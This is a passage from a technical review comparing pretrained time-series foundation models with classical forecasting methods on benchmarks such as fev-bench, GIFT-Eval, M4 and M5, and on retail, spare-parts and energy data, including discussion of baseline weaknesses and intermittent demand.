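Here $E_r$ is the model's error on task $r$, $B_r$ is seasonal naive's error on the same task, and $R$ is the number of tasks. The expression in brackets, with its root, is a geometric mean. Halving the error and doubling it cancel out, so ratios of 0.5 and 2 average to 1, where an ordinary mean would give 1.25. Shchur and colleagues keep every ratio between 0.01 and 100 so that one very bad forecast cannot determine the result.

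The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks, regardless of margin, with each tie counting as half a win. It contains the same information as the average rank that GIFT-Eval publishes, but it changes whenever someone adds a model to the benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks and three methods, with these MASE values:

| Task | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | Foundation model | AutoARIMA's ratio | Foundation model's ratio |
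|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly load | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Daily sales | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Monthly sales | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.25 |

The foundation model's ratios multiply to 0.5, which has a cube root of 0.79, so its skill score is 21%, compared with 10% for AutoARIMA. On monthly sales, however, its error is 25% higher than seasonal naive's and 39% higher than AutoARIMA's. A planner who has only monthly sales and chooses by skill score would pick the worst of the three methods. The foundation model and AutoARIMA tie on win rate, since each wins four of its six comparisons.

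A ranking could also change if the benchmark had included different tasks. Shchur and colleagues estimate how much with a bootstrap. They draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. They compare two models on that draw and repeat the procedure 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval. If the interval for one model's skill relative to another excludes zero, the advantage does not depend on a handful of tasks.

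Resampling three tasks with replacement gives 27 equally likely draws, and AutoARIMA beats the foundation model in ten of them. The interval for the foundation model's advantage runs from −39% (when monthly sales are drawn three times) to +44% (when hourly load is drawn three times), so three such tasks would be far too few to establish a winner.

These intervals account only for the choice of tasks. M5 has a single test window, and the procedure does not account for how M5 scores might have differed in another month. The bootstrap also treats daily, weekly and monthly M5 sales as three independent tasks, though they are the same sales totalled over different periods. The published intervals are therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

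### The standings in 2026

These are the results on fev-bench, with skill scores relative to seasonal naive:

| Model | Skill, quantile loss | Win rate, quantile loss | Skill, MASE | Win rate, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 91.4% | 35.5% | 87.2% |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 83.3% | 30.0% | 77.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 79.6% | 30.2% | 76.1% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 39.3% | 67.4% | 27.2% | 62.4% |
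| Chronos-Bolt | 38.9% | 67.0% | 26.5% | 61.3% |
| Statistical ensemble | 20.7% | 45.5% | 16.4% | 47.7% |
| AutoARIMA | 21.3% | 41.4% | 11.6% | 36.2% |
| AutoTheta | 5.5% | 27.9% | 11.0% | 33.3% |
| AutoETS | −26.8% | 33.0% | 2.3% | 33.1% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 19.6% | 0% | 20.0% |

Chronos-2's lead over every other model on quantile loss is too large to be due to chance in task selection, according to the bootstrap. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 are too close to separate. Part of Chronos-2's lead comes from covariates. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, its skill is 47.0% with them and 40.9% without. Moirai 2.0's score is close to Chronos-Bolt's partly because the maintainers substitute Chronos-Bolt's score on the 28 tasks whose data Moirai 2.0's developers report training on.

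The ensemble is the best classical method in the table. Its MASE is 83.6% of seasonal naive's, while Chronos-Bolt's is 73.5%, so Chronos-Bolt's error is 12% lower than the ensemble's. TiRex's is 16% lower and Chronos-2's is 23% lower. On quantile loss, the gaps for the three models are 23%, 28% and 34%, respectively, so the pretrained models' advantage is larger for quantile forecasts than for point forecasts. AutoETS wins a third of its comparisons on quantile loss, but its skill is strongly negative, so its intervals must be very poor on some tasks.

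Pretrained models lead classical forecasters by much more on GIFT-Eval than on fev-bench. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) computed pooled quantile losses from the July 2026 result files, scaled so that seasonal naive scores 1. Chronos-2 scored 0.485, TimesFM-2.5 0.490, Moirai 2.0 0.516 and AutoARIMA 0.912. TimesFM-2.5's loss is 46% below AutoARIMA's on GIFT-Eval and 27% below on fev-bench. Neither set of results includes TimesFM-3, which Google reports is the top-ranked pretrained model on three public benchmarks.

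### What the averages hide

GIFT-Eval's task-level scores as of mid-2025 show where the advantage arises. The table compares TiRex with AutoARIMA by the geometric mean of their quantile-loss ratios on the 56 tasks where AutoARIMA appears to have its own score.

| Frequency | Tasks | TiRex's quantile loss compared with AutoARIMA's |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly or finer | 26 | 54% lower |
| Daily or weekly | 23 | 28% lower |
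| Monthly, quarterly or yearly | 7 | 3% lower |

TiRex has the lower loss on 51 of the 56 tasks, but its advantage shrinks quickly as the data become less frequent. The last row covers few tasks and depends heavily on one of them, monthly births in the United States, where TiRex's loss is 70% higher than AutoARIMA's. Without that task, TiRex would lead by 11% in that row.

fev-bench has the same tendency. Shchur and colleagues recomputed the scores with equal weight for each frequency group, so that monthly, quarterly and yearly series count for more. The ranking of the pretrained models hardly changed, but the statistical ensemble's win rate on quantile loss rose from 45.5% to 52.7%. Chronos-Bolt's advantage over the ensemble fell from 23% to 17%. They also publish a 20-task subset meant to reproduce the full ranking at a lower cost. TiRex's quantile skill is almost the same on the subset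 (43.4%) as on the full benchmark, while AutoARIMA's jumps from 21.3% to 31.4%. The classical methods' scores are much more sensitive to the choice of tasks.

Results also differ among the sales, solar and air-quality tasks. The next table gives MASE on nine GIFT-Eval tasks for the model versions available in mid-2025. The air-quality data come from KDD Cup 2018.

| Task | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | Chronos-Bolt | TimesFM 2.0 | Moirai 1.1 | TiRex |
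|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store sales, daily | 1.13 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Store sales, weekly | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Restaurant visitors, daily | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Car parts, monthly | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Solar output, daily | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Solar output, weekly | 1.47 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.53 | 1.13 |
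| Solar output, hourly, 30 days ahead | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Air pollution, daily | 1.50 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Air pollution, hourly, 30 days ahead | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

All four pretrained models beat AutoARIMA on all four retail tasks, by 4% to 27%. On daily solar output they beat it by only 2–4%. On weekly solar output AutoARIMA beats TimesFM 2.0 and Moirai 1.1 and is level with TiRex. TimesFM 2.0 ranks far ahead of AutoARIMA in the pooled ranking, but when forecasting hourly solar output 30 days ahead, its error is 19% higher than seasonal naive's. Only TiRex clearly beats AutoARIMA on that task.

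AutoARIMA has the lowest error on the daily air-pollution data, though only by 2–3%. The pretrained models have much lower error on the hourly data, but TiRex had trained on data from the same competition, so the result is weaker evidence of zero-shot skill.

The ranking of pretrained models can also matter less than it appears to. On M5, as included in Chronos's test sets, TiRex has a MASE of 0.904, Chronos-Bolt 0.915, TimesFM 2.0 0.919 and Moirai 1.1 0.927. For a retailer with data like Walmart's, choosing Moirai 1.1 over TiRex would increase MASE by at most 2.5%.

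### Are the classical baselines weak?

The statistician Christoph Bergmeir argued in 2024 that foundation models had not performed nearly as well as their developers claimed. Hyndman calls his article, *LLMs and Foundational Models: Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped*, the strongest independent critique of the field. Bergmeir's main complaint is that papers omit strong classical methods, choose them selectively or run them badly, for instance by testing a single method when earlier studies had established a combination as the strongest baseline. Hyndman advises readers to check whether the classical methods were tuned and averaged as they were in the studies that established their reputation.

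GIFT-Eval is open to this objection. Chen and Wang point out that its maintainers replace a statistical method's result with seasonal naive's whenever a run exceeds the time limit, and that the result files do not record which results were replaced. On 41 of the 97 tasks, AutoARIMA and seasonal naive have the same MASE and the same quantile loss to three digits. All 41 use hourly or finer data, which AutoARIMA is slowest to fit. The AutoARIMA scores on those tasks are almost certainly seasonal naive's.

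These replacements exaggerate the pretrained models' lead but do not account for all of it. TiRex's quantile loss is 45% below the published AutoARIMA figure over all 97 tasks, and 39% below over the 56 remaining tasks. Excluding the nine of those 56 that TiRex had trained on makes no material difference.

A second weakness is that Chronos's test sets list a seasonal period of 1 for their daily series, including M5. With that setting, seasonal naive forecasts each of the next 28 days with the last day's sales, and AutoARIMA has no seasonal terms for the weekly cycle. GIFT-Eval's daily results suggest that its classical methods ran with the same setting. Daily births in the United States have a strong weekly pattern because fewer babies are born at weekends, but AutoARIMA's MASE on them is 1.58 and seasonal naive's is 1.86, compared with 0.40 for TiRex. A classical model with a period of 7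 should come much closer to TiRex. Some of the pretrained models' advantage on daily sales and restaurant visits may therefore come from a setting that analysts would correct in practice.

Every pooled score is a ratio to seasonal naive's score, so it also depends on how well seasonal naive does. Between mid-2025 and July 2026, AutoARIMA's pooled quantile loss on GIFT-Eval rose from 0.77 to 0.912, and the scores of three neural baselines, N-BEATS, DLinear and DeepAR, also rose by 18–19%. It is more likely that the maintainers replaced seasonal naive's results with better ones, which raised every other model's ratio, than that four unrelated methods became worse by the same proportion. Percentages from different editions of the leaderboard are therefore not comparable, though the ratio between two models in the same edition still is.

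The neural baselines are also at a disadvantage. Chen and Wang note that when a model produces only point forecasts, the benchmark can treat each one as a single predicted sample. The quantile loss then scores the model as if it were certain of its forecast.

fev-bench avoids several of these problems. Shchur and colleagues include a combination, which answers Bergmeir's complaint about single methods. They also publish the number of failures. The ensemble and AutoARIMA each exceeded the six-hour limit on four tasks and AutoETS on three, and they received seasonal naive's score there. Four tasks out of 100 can change little. If the ensemble had halved seasonal naive's error on all four, its skill on MASE would have risen from 16.4% to 18.7%, still well short of Chronos-Bolt's 26.5%.

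fev-bench limits the classical methods to 1,000 steps of history and a seasonal period of at most 200, and these limits probably matter more. Forty-six of the 100 tasks use hourly or finer data. For readings taken every five minutes, 1,000 steps cover three and a half days, and the daily cycle of 288 steps exceeds the cap. The classical methods therefore cannot represent the daily cycle properly on the 13 tasks that use one-minute or five-minute data. The limits reduce computing time, which is a real disadvantage of the classical methods, but they also mean that the pretrained models lead by the most on the tasks where the benchmark restricts the classical methods most.

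### A test on the M4 competition

The M4 competition offers a better check of the objection because its strongest entries are public. Its organisers collected 100,000 series and compared 61 methods in 2018. Ebrahim and colleagues randomly drew 1,000 monthly series from those with at least ten years of data. Every method forecast the official 18-month test period. They ran AutoARIMA, AutoETS and Theta with default settings and the correct seasonal period of 12, averaged the three forecasts as a further baseline, and ran the pretrained models zero-shot. They also downloaded the ten best competitors' submitted forecasts and scored them on the same series.

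M4 ranks methods by the overall weighted average (OWA), which compares a method's errors with those of Naive2. Naive2 repeats the last value after removing any seasonal pattern that a statistical test detects. The OWA is the mean of two ratios, the method's MASE divided by Naive2's and its sMAPE divided by Naive2's. sMAPE is a percentage error that divides by the average size of the outcome and the forecast. AutoARIMA's sMAPE was 8.50 against 9.22 for Naive2, a ratio of 0.922, and its MASE was 0.939 against 1.092, a ratio of 0.860. Its OWA was therefore 0.891.

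| Method | OWA | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| FFORMA, second in M4 overall | 0.831 | 0.889 |
| Smyl's hybrid, winner of M4 | 0.848 | 0.907 |
| TiRex | 0.855 | 0.916 |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov, sixth in M4 | 0.858 | 0.916 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 | 0.917 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.864 | 0.922 |
| Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.868 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.891 | 0.939 |
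| AutoETS | 0.900 | 0.966 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.900 | 0.971 |
| Naive2 | 1.000 | 1.092 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 | 1.306 |

A pretrained model's advantage here depends on the baseline. TiRex's OWA is 26% lower than seasonal naive's, 4% lower than AutoARIMA's and 1.5% lower than the plain combination's. It is 3% higher than that of FFORMA, which weights several forecasting methods according to the features of each series. Chronos-Bolt does worse than AutoARIMA and matches AutoETS, even though Amazon trained the original Chronos on the earlier part of the M4 monthly series and may have trained Chronos-Bolt on it too.

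Bergmeir's objection is therefore correct for data of this kind. A paper that compared TiRex only with seasonal naive would report a large improvement, but TiRex barely improves on a simple average of three default methods. That average needs no tuning, only the knowledge that the data are monthly.

The statistical ensemble in fev-bench follows the design of Petropoulos and Svetunkov, whose method is also in this test. On the long monthly M4 series, their method and TiRex have the same MASE, 30% below seasonal naive's. On fev-bench, which mixes minute, hourly, daily and slower data, TiRex's reduction is again 30%, but the ensemble's is only 16%. The gap on fev-bench is therefore not due to a weak choice of classical method. The more likely reasons are the ensemble's restricted inputs and the nature of high-frequency data, but the pooled scores cannot separate the two.

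The pretrained models again do relatively better at forecasting ranges of outcomes. Ebrahim and colleagues scored each method's 80% intervals with a measure that adds the interval's width to a penalty for every outcome outside it. TiRex's score was 8% better than the plain combination's and 10% better than AutoARIMA's, and its intervals covered 80.1% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals were too narrow and covered only 76.1%.

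Differences of one or two per cent between methods in this test mean little. The M4 entries' scores on these 1,000 series differ by up to 0.03 from their published scores on all monthly series, which is as large as the gaps between the entries. Ebrahim and colleagues also ranked 22 methods on each series and tested the average ranks. TiRex, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, the plain combination and six competition entries were statistically indistinguishable from the best method. AutoARIMA and Chronos-Bolt ranked significantly worse than the best. When Ebrahim and colleagues added two earlier forecast origins, TimesFM-3 beat AutoARIMA on 52.6% of the series and the combination on 48.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

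The sample's long histories favour the classical methods. Its series have a median length of 281 months, against 202 for all of M4's monthly series. Reweighting the sample to match M4's monthly series lengths left TimesFM-3's OWA almost unchanged, at 0.861. But reweighting cannot represent series shorter than ten years, which make up about a third of M4's monthly data. When Ebrahim and colleagues cut the histories to two years, TiRex and TimesFM moved ahead of every classical method.

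## Comparisons on retail sales

Retailers need to forecast thousands of daily sales series, each for one product in one shop, and these are usually not as long or smooth as the M4 monthly series. The best-known public data are Walmart's M5 series, from a 2020 forecasting competition. They cover 3,049 products in ten stores across three US states, with prices and a calendar of holidays and events.

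### Why sales are hard to forecast

Many products sell nothing on most days, a pattern that forecasters call intermittent demand. Promotions and price cuts cause sales spikes that last a few days, and a model that receives only past sales cannot predict when the next one will start. Shops also constantly launch and withdraw products, and a product launched in spring has no previous Christmas sales from which to estimate a Christmas peak.

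Total sales are much easier to forecast than sales of individual products. One product's daily sales in one store are mostly noise, but random variation largely cancels in the total for thousands of products, leaving a regular weekly pattern. The M5 competition therefore scored forecasts at twelve levels, from one product in one store to the total for all stores. Its error measure, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), works like the MASE but with squared errors. It divides the mean squared error over the test period by that of a naive forecast on the history, then takes the square root. The competition gave more weight to series with larger sales and averaged the twelve levels. The winning entry scored 0.20 on the total and 0.88 on single products in single stores.

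### Bread, restaurant meals and toys

Private data are a good test of pretrained models because the series are unlikely to be in any training corpus. Della Mura (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Foundation Models and Classical Methods*, forecast next-day sales of 48 frequently sold products at the main branch of an organic bakery in Linz, Austria, using records from January 2022 to June 2025. For roughly the last year of the records, every method forecast each day's sales from the previous 912 days. The error measure is the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), the sum of the absolute errors divided by total sales.

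| Method | WAPE, all days | WAPE without Sundays |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-MoE (a 2024 variant of Moirai) | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Median of the last four same weekdays | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Exponential smoothing (ETS) | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Prophet (trend, cycles and holidays added together) | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| TinyTimeMixer (a small pretrained model from IBM) | 0.48 | 0.35 |

Moirai-MoE beats ETS only on Sundays, when sales are normally zero and the baker needs no forecast, and ties with it on the other six days. The ETS model was also a weak version of the method, because Della Mura used the first of four additive forms that would fit and did not compare them by AIC.

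Moirai-MoE did better on irregular products. Its WAPE was 0.12 lower than the best rival's on the hardest sixth of the range, but a rival was slightly ahead on the easiest third. TinyTimeMixer had nearly twice the error of ETS, so pretraining alone does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Further training on the bakery's own data cut TinyTimeMixer's median WAPE by 0.10, but its error was still higher than that of the best classical methods.

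Restaurants are a harder case because the horizon is longer. *Benchmarking Time Series Forecasting Models* (2025) compares forecasts of hourly sales 14 days ahead, or 336 steps, using data from a chain with thousands of restaurants in Germany. Machine-learning models that combine other models' forecasts performed strongly using weather, calendar events and the time of day. Chronos and TimesFM were competitive with them using little more than past sales. This second result may be more useful to a chain without a data science team, though it is evidence that the pretrained models save effort, not that they are more accurate.

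Nascimento (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Classical Models and Foundation Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, used weekly sales of camcorders, media tablets and toys from 2022 to 2024 to test forecasts for March–April 2024, when demand was stable, and November–December 2024, which included holidays and promotions. Moirai and TimeGPT, a commercial pretrained model from Nixtla, were more accurate than seasonal ARIMA and Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, mainly in the volatile weeks. The classical models remained competitive when demand was stable. Their weaker holiday forecasts may be largely because the data included only two earlier holiday seasons from which to estimate a peak. However, three series and two test windows are too few to rule out chance.

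### Products that rarely sell

Suppose a product has a 30% chance of selling on any day and sells 5 units on average when it does. Average demand is $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ units a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every sale be exactly 5 units, and compare a forecast of zero with a forecast of the mean:

| Daily forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ | $0.3 \times 25 = 7.5$ |
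| 1.5 | $0.7 \times 1.5 + 0.3 \times 3.5 = 2.1$ | $0.7 \times 2.25 + 0.3 \times 12.25 = 5.25$ |

Forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error, and forecasting the mean minimises expected squared error. The median here is zero, so a method that always predicts zero sales does well in a MASE ranking but poorly in an RMSSE ranking. Most pretrained models report their median as the point forecast, which gives them an advantage on MASE unrelated to how well they recognise patterns.

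The classical methods for such products estimate the mean. Croston's method, from 1972, smooths the sizes of sales and the gaps between them separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed gap. Here the average size is 5 and the average gap is 3.33 days, so the forecast is 1.5 a day. A simpler approach ignores the order of the observations and uses their overall distribution as the forecast. *fable.intermittent* (2026), which introduces a software package for such series, calls these static distributions a solid benchmark.

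Ebrahim and colleagues simulated this kind of product. Each period had a 30% chance of a sale, sale sizes varied around a mean of 5, and sales did not depend on earlier periods. They generated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 periods, and forecast the next 12 periods. The ranges below cover the four lengths. Bias is the average of forecast minus outcome, on the same scale as the MASE.

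| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 | −0.72 to −0.67 | none |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 | −0.67 to −0.57 | 0.288–0.325 |
| TiRex, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.80 | −0.67 to −0.58 | 0.289–0.324 |
| Chronos-Bolt, median | 0.71–0.79 | 0.76–0.79 | −0.59 to −0.54 | 0.294–0.328 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its nine quantiles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 | −0.06 to −0.01 | 0.288–0.325 |
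| AutoARIMA | 0.92–1.00 | 0.70–0.77 | −0.05 to −0.03 | 0.341–0.380 |
| History's own mean and quantiles | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 | −0.07 to −0.02 | 0.282–0.314 |

On the MASE, TimesFM-3 beat AutoARIMA and six specialist methods, including Croston's, at every length. But always forecasting zero beat TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3's median forecast has nearly the same bias as the zero forecast, so a shop that based its orders on it would persistently run out of stock. Averaging the model's nine quantiles removes almost all of the bias and makes its RMSSE about as good as the specialist methods', without changing the model.

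The quantile losses are a fairer test of what the networks have learned. TimesFM-3's loss was about 15% lower than the classical methods', but those methods based their intervals on bell-shaped distributions that gave some probability to negative sales. The quantiles of the product's past sales, which require only sorting, scored slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length. The other pretrained models scored about the same as TimesFM-3.

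The simulated sales were independent over time, so there was no temporal pattern for a network to learn, and a method based only on the distribution of past sales was close to ideal. Real sales vary by day of the week and products slowly change in popularity, which leaves more room for a better model. The simulation still shows that a low MASE on sparse sales is not evidence of skill unless the comparison includes a forecast of zero.

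### From a forecast to an order

A planner who cannot carry unsold stock over to the next day should order a quantile of demand that depends on two costs. If each missed sale costs $c_u$ and each unsold unit costs $c_o$, the best quantile level is:

$$\tau = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

If a missed sale costs 4 euros and an unsold unit costs 1 euro, the quantile level is 0.8. For the product in the example, the 0.8 quantile is 5 units. Ordering 5 wastes 5 euros on 70% of days, or 3.50 euros a day on average, whereas ordering none loses 20 euros on 30% of days, or 6 euros a day on average. If the two costs were equal, the level would be 0.5 and the planner would be right to order nothing. The median is therefore a sensible order only when a missed sale costs no more than an unsold unit.

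An order for goods that keep longer must cover total demand until the next delivery, but daily quantiles do not add up to quantiles of that total. The example product sells an average of 10.5 units a week, and its weekly total has a median of 10 and a 0.9 quantile of 20. Adding up seven daily medians gives zero, and adding up seven daily 0.9 quantiles gives 35. Since most current models output separate quantiles for each day, a planner who orders weekly should add up the sales history into weekly totals and forecast those directly.

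Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared 38 forecasting methods on a logistics company's spare parts, for which 70% of the monthly values were zero. They used each method's forecasts to set stock levels under the same ordering rule, then replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as completed only if every item was available. The more accurate methods tended to complete fewer orders, with a correlation of −0.555 between a method's rank on accuracy and its rank on completed orders (95% interval −0.78 to −0.26).

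The direction of the errors helps explain this. A weighted moving average was the most accurate method, followed by two versions of Chronos-Bolt, and these three had little bias or forecast too low. Croston's method ranked 35th on accuracy, but specialist methods like it forecast too much during periods without demand, which keeps parts in stock. The share of completed orders ignores the cost of extra stock, so it favours high forecasts. Changing how Chronos-2 scales its input, without retraining it, raised its share of completed orders from 54% to 63%.

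Spare parts are an extreme case. Chin and colleagues note that earlier work on the M5 data, which are smoother than spare-parts demand, found a weak positive link between forecast accuracy and stock performance.

### Walmart's sales, level by level

Results on M5 show how these errors change when a retailer adds up forecasts. *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (Yang, Cao and Liu, 2025) scores the original Chronos at all twelve levels of aggregation. *AME-TS* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) does the same for its own pretrained model from Amazon Web Services, which was not trained on M5. The table gives the weighted RMSSE at some of these levels.

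| Level | M5 winner | AME-TS, zero-shot | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.20 | 0.37 | 3.19 |
| Each store | 0.40 | 0.54 | 2.81 |
| Each department in each store | 0.57 | 0.68 | 2.44 |
| Each product, all stores | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| Each product in each store | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Average of all twelve levels | 0.52 | 0.61 | 2.44 |

For single products in single stores, Chronos's error was only 7% higher than the winner's, but for total sales it was 16 times the winner's. Adding up median forecasts would produce this pattern. If the median forecast for thousands of slow-selling products is zero, each forecast is reasonable by itself, but their sum leaves out a large part of the store's sales. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that pretrained models struggle when sales data differ from their training data, but a general failure of that kind should also have produced large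 errors for individual products.

AME-TS also produces median forecasts because it was trained with an absolute-error loss. Its moderate errors at the upper levels suggest that Wang and colleagues forecast the totals directly from past totals, which avoids the problem.

Without any training on Walmart data, AME-TS beat the M5 competition winner, a combination of many decision-tree models with hand-made features, at all three product levels. After further training on M5, with the day of the week as a covariate, its average error was 0.506 against the winner's 0.520, a margin of under 3%. Its errors were 13–22% lower at the product levels but higher at some of the more aggregated levels. The winner had to submit forecasts before the test data were public, while Wang and colleagues used test data that had been public for years.

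Wang and colleagues did not compare AME-TS zero-shot with other pretrained models, because many recent ones were trained on M5. Such a model's error on M5 may be low partly because its training data included the same sales.

In *Transfer Learning Approaches for Business Forecasting*, Azevedo (2024) tested an earlier generation of models on all 30,490 product series, again for the last 28 days. Without further training, the MASE was 0.997 for TimesFM, 1.03–1.05 for Moirai and 1.09–1.11 for Chronos, whose largest version did no better than its smallest. Further training on M5 reduced TimesFM's error to 0.967 but raised Moirai's to 1.46–1.48, although Moirai's probabilistic score improved. Azevedo suspects overfitting, but a switch from median to mean point forecasts could also have this effect. In the worked example, that switch raises the absolute error by 40% without changing the predicted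 distribution.

### Prices, promotions and holidays

A classical model can use promotions too. AutoARIMA with covariates first relates sales to the price or promotion and then fits an ARIMA model to what is left:

$$y_t = \beta x_t + \eta_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the covariate, $\beta$ is its effect on sales, and $\eta_t$ follows an ARIMA process. The software estimates $\beta$ separately for each product, so it cannot estimate the effect of a discount on a product that the shop has never discounted. A model trained on many products at once, as the M5 winner was, can learn the effect from the other products.

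Potapczynski, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, compared AutoARIMA with price and promotion covariates against pretrained models on M5. One of these was their own ApolloPFN, a network with 11 million parameters that they trained only on simulated series with covariates. These are the RMSSE scores for series within each store:

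| Series | AutoARIMA with covariates | Chronos-Large, sales history only | ApolloPFN with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, daily | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.874 |
| Product, weekly | 1.452 | 1.628 | 1.429 |
| Product, monthly | 2.463 | 2.476 | 2.245 |
| Category, daily | 0.845 | 0.887 | 0.834 |
| Category, weekly | 1.775 | 1.704 | 1.663 |
| Category, monthly | 2.117 | 2.259 | 2.052 |

AutoARIMA beat Chronos-Large in five of the six rows, and on daily product sales it had the lowest error of all seven methods tested. It may have done well there because it had the prices and because the RMSSE penalises median forecasts on products with many zeros. ApolloPFN, which had the same covariates, beat AutoARIMA by 1–9% in the five rows other than daily product sales.

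The state totals are less favourable to AutoARIMA. On daily category sales by state, it did worse than Chronos-Large, scoring 0.900 against 0.565. But Prophet, which is also fitted separately to each series, scored 0.525, so the gap probably reflects how AutoARIMA handled those series rather than a general weakness of classical methods. Across the state and store results, AutoARIMA with covariates beat Chronos-Large in eight of twelve comparisons. Potapczynski and colleagues did not test Chronos-2, which accepts covariates.

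In another example, price mattered a great deal for forecasting the weekly sales of one M5 product. Without price data, ApolloPFN repeated an earlier pattern and forecast a fall in demand, but when given the price, its forecast followed the product's recent sales. One chosen product cannot establish how often price makes such a difference, but Chronos-2 also gained from covariates in fev-bench.

Covariates do not always help, however. In the Linz bakery, Della Mura gave Prophet extra data on weather and holidays, including school holidays and the working days between a public holiday and a weekend. Weather data improved the forecasts for about a third of the products and holiday data for about a quarter, but both made the typical forecast slightly worse. The weather data were the actual conditions on the day, so a baker relying on a weather forecast could expect even less benefit. Prophet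 already had a built-in calendar of Austrian public holidays, so the extra holiday data may have added little.

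## Comparisons on electricity load, solar and wind power, and prices

Grid operators, network companies and power traders forecast hourly or quarter-hourly series, usually one to four days ahead. These series differ so much that an average result across "energy" data means little for any one series.

National load is the combined demand of millions of users, whose individual habits largely cancel out, so it is smooth, with strong daily and weekly cycles and a slower response to temperature. One household's load is noisy, because ovens, kettles and showers go on at irregular times. Solar output is zero at night and follows a predictable curve on clear days, but cloud can remove most of it. Wind output has at most a weak daily cycle and can fall from high to almost nothing within a day. Wholesale prices follow the cycles of load, jump when supply is short and can turn negative when there is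 too much wind and solar power.

### The FETS benchmark

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compares foundation models with machine-learning models on 54 energy series in nine categories, including car charging, heat and grid flows. Every model forecast one, two and three days ahead from 35 starting points, which cover about seven weeks of each series at the usual 15-minute resolution.

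Obermeier and colleagues compared the foundation models with XGBoost and random forests, two methods that dominate practical energy forecasting. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A random forest averages many trees grown on random samples of the data. Both were trained and tuned separately for each series, using its full history with calendar and weather features. The foundation models received between 672 and 8,000 past values, or about one to twelve weeks at 15-minute resolution.

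The error measure is the normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE), the root mean squared error divided by the average absolute value of the series. These are the median errors:

| Series | Chronos-2, past values only | Chronos-2 with covariates | TiRex-2 with covariates | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, regional and industrial load | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.108 |
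| Household load | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| Wind and solar output | 0.562 | 0.347 | 0.334 | 0.508 | 0.603 |
| Prices | 0.331 | 0.308 | 0.323 | 0.462 | 0.456 |
| All 54 series | 0.573 | 0.472 | 0.474 | 0.611 | 0.696 |

With covariates, Chronos-2's overall median error is 23% below XGBoost's and 32% below the random forest's, and TiRex-2's is level with Chronos-2's. In Obermeier and colleagues' per-series rankings, Chronos-2 also placed significantly ahead of both tree methods. Without covariates, its median error is only 6% below XGBoost's.

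Part of the lead may come from XGBoost forecasting one step at a time and using each forecast as an input to the next, so that errors could build up over as many as 288 steps. A second version, which forecast all the steps at once, cut the error on load from 0.063 to 0.052 and on household load from 0.985 to 0.783, slightly better than Chronos-2. But it did worse than the first version on wind and solar, and its overall median was 0.644. Better tuning might also have helped the trees, since the search for settings used at most the last 5,000 steps of the training data, about 52 days.

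After further training on each series, Chronos-2 had the lowest error in 18% of the individual comparisons, more than any other model, but its overall median error rose to 0.599. The training improved forecasts for a minority of series and made others much worse, perhaps because a single series is too little data for a network of that size.

Memorisation probably does not explain the results. Obermeier and colleagues found none of their series in the training sources disclosed by the developers. On the series least likely to have leaked, TiRex-2 scored 0.36 and Chronos-2 0.38, compared with 0.46 for XGBoost.

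More importantly, FETS does not include AutoARIMA, AutoETS or seasonal naive. Obermeier and colleagues leave classical methods to the general benchmarks. FETS is therefore good evidence that foundation models can replace tree-based models built for one series, but not that they beat a well-specified classical method.

### What makes an energy series predictable

The errors in the table range from about 4% of the average level for load to about 79% for households. Obermeier and colleagues relate such differences to spectral entropy, which measures how widely the variation in a series is spread across cycle lengths.

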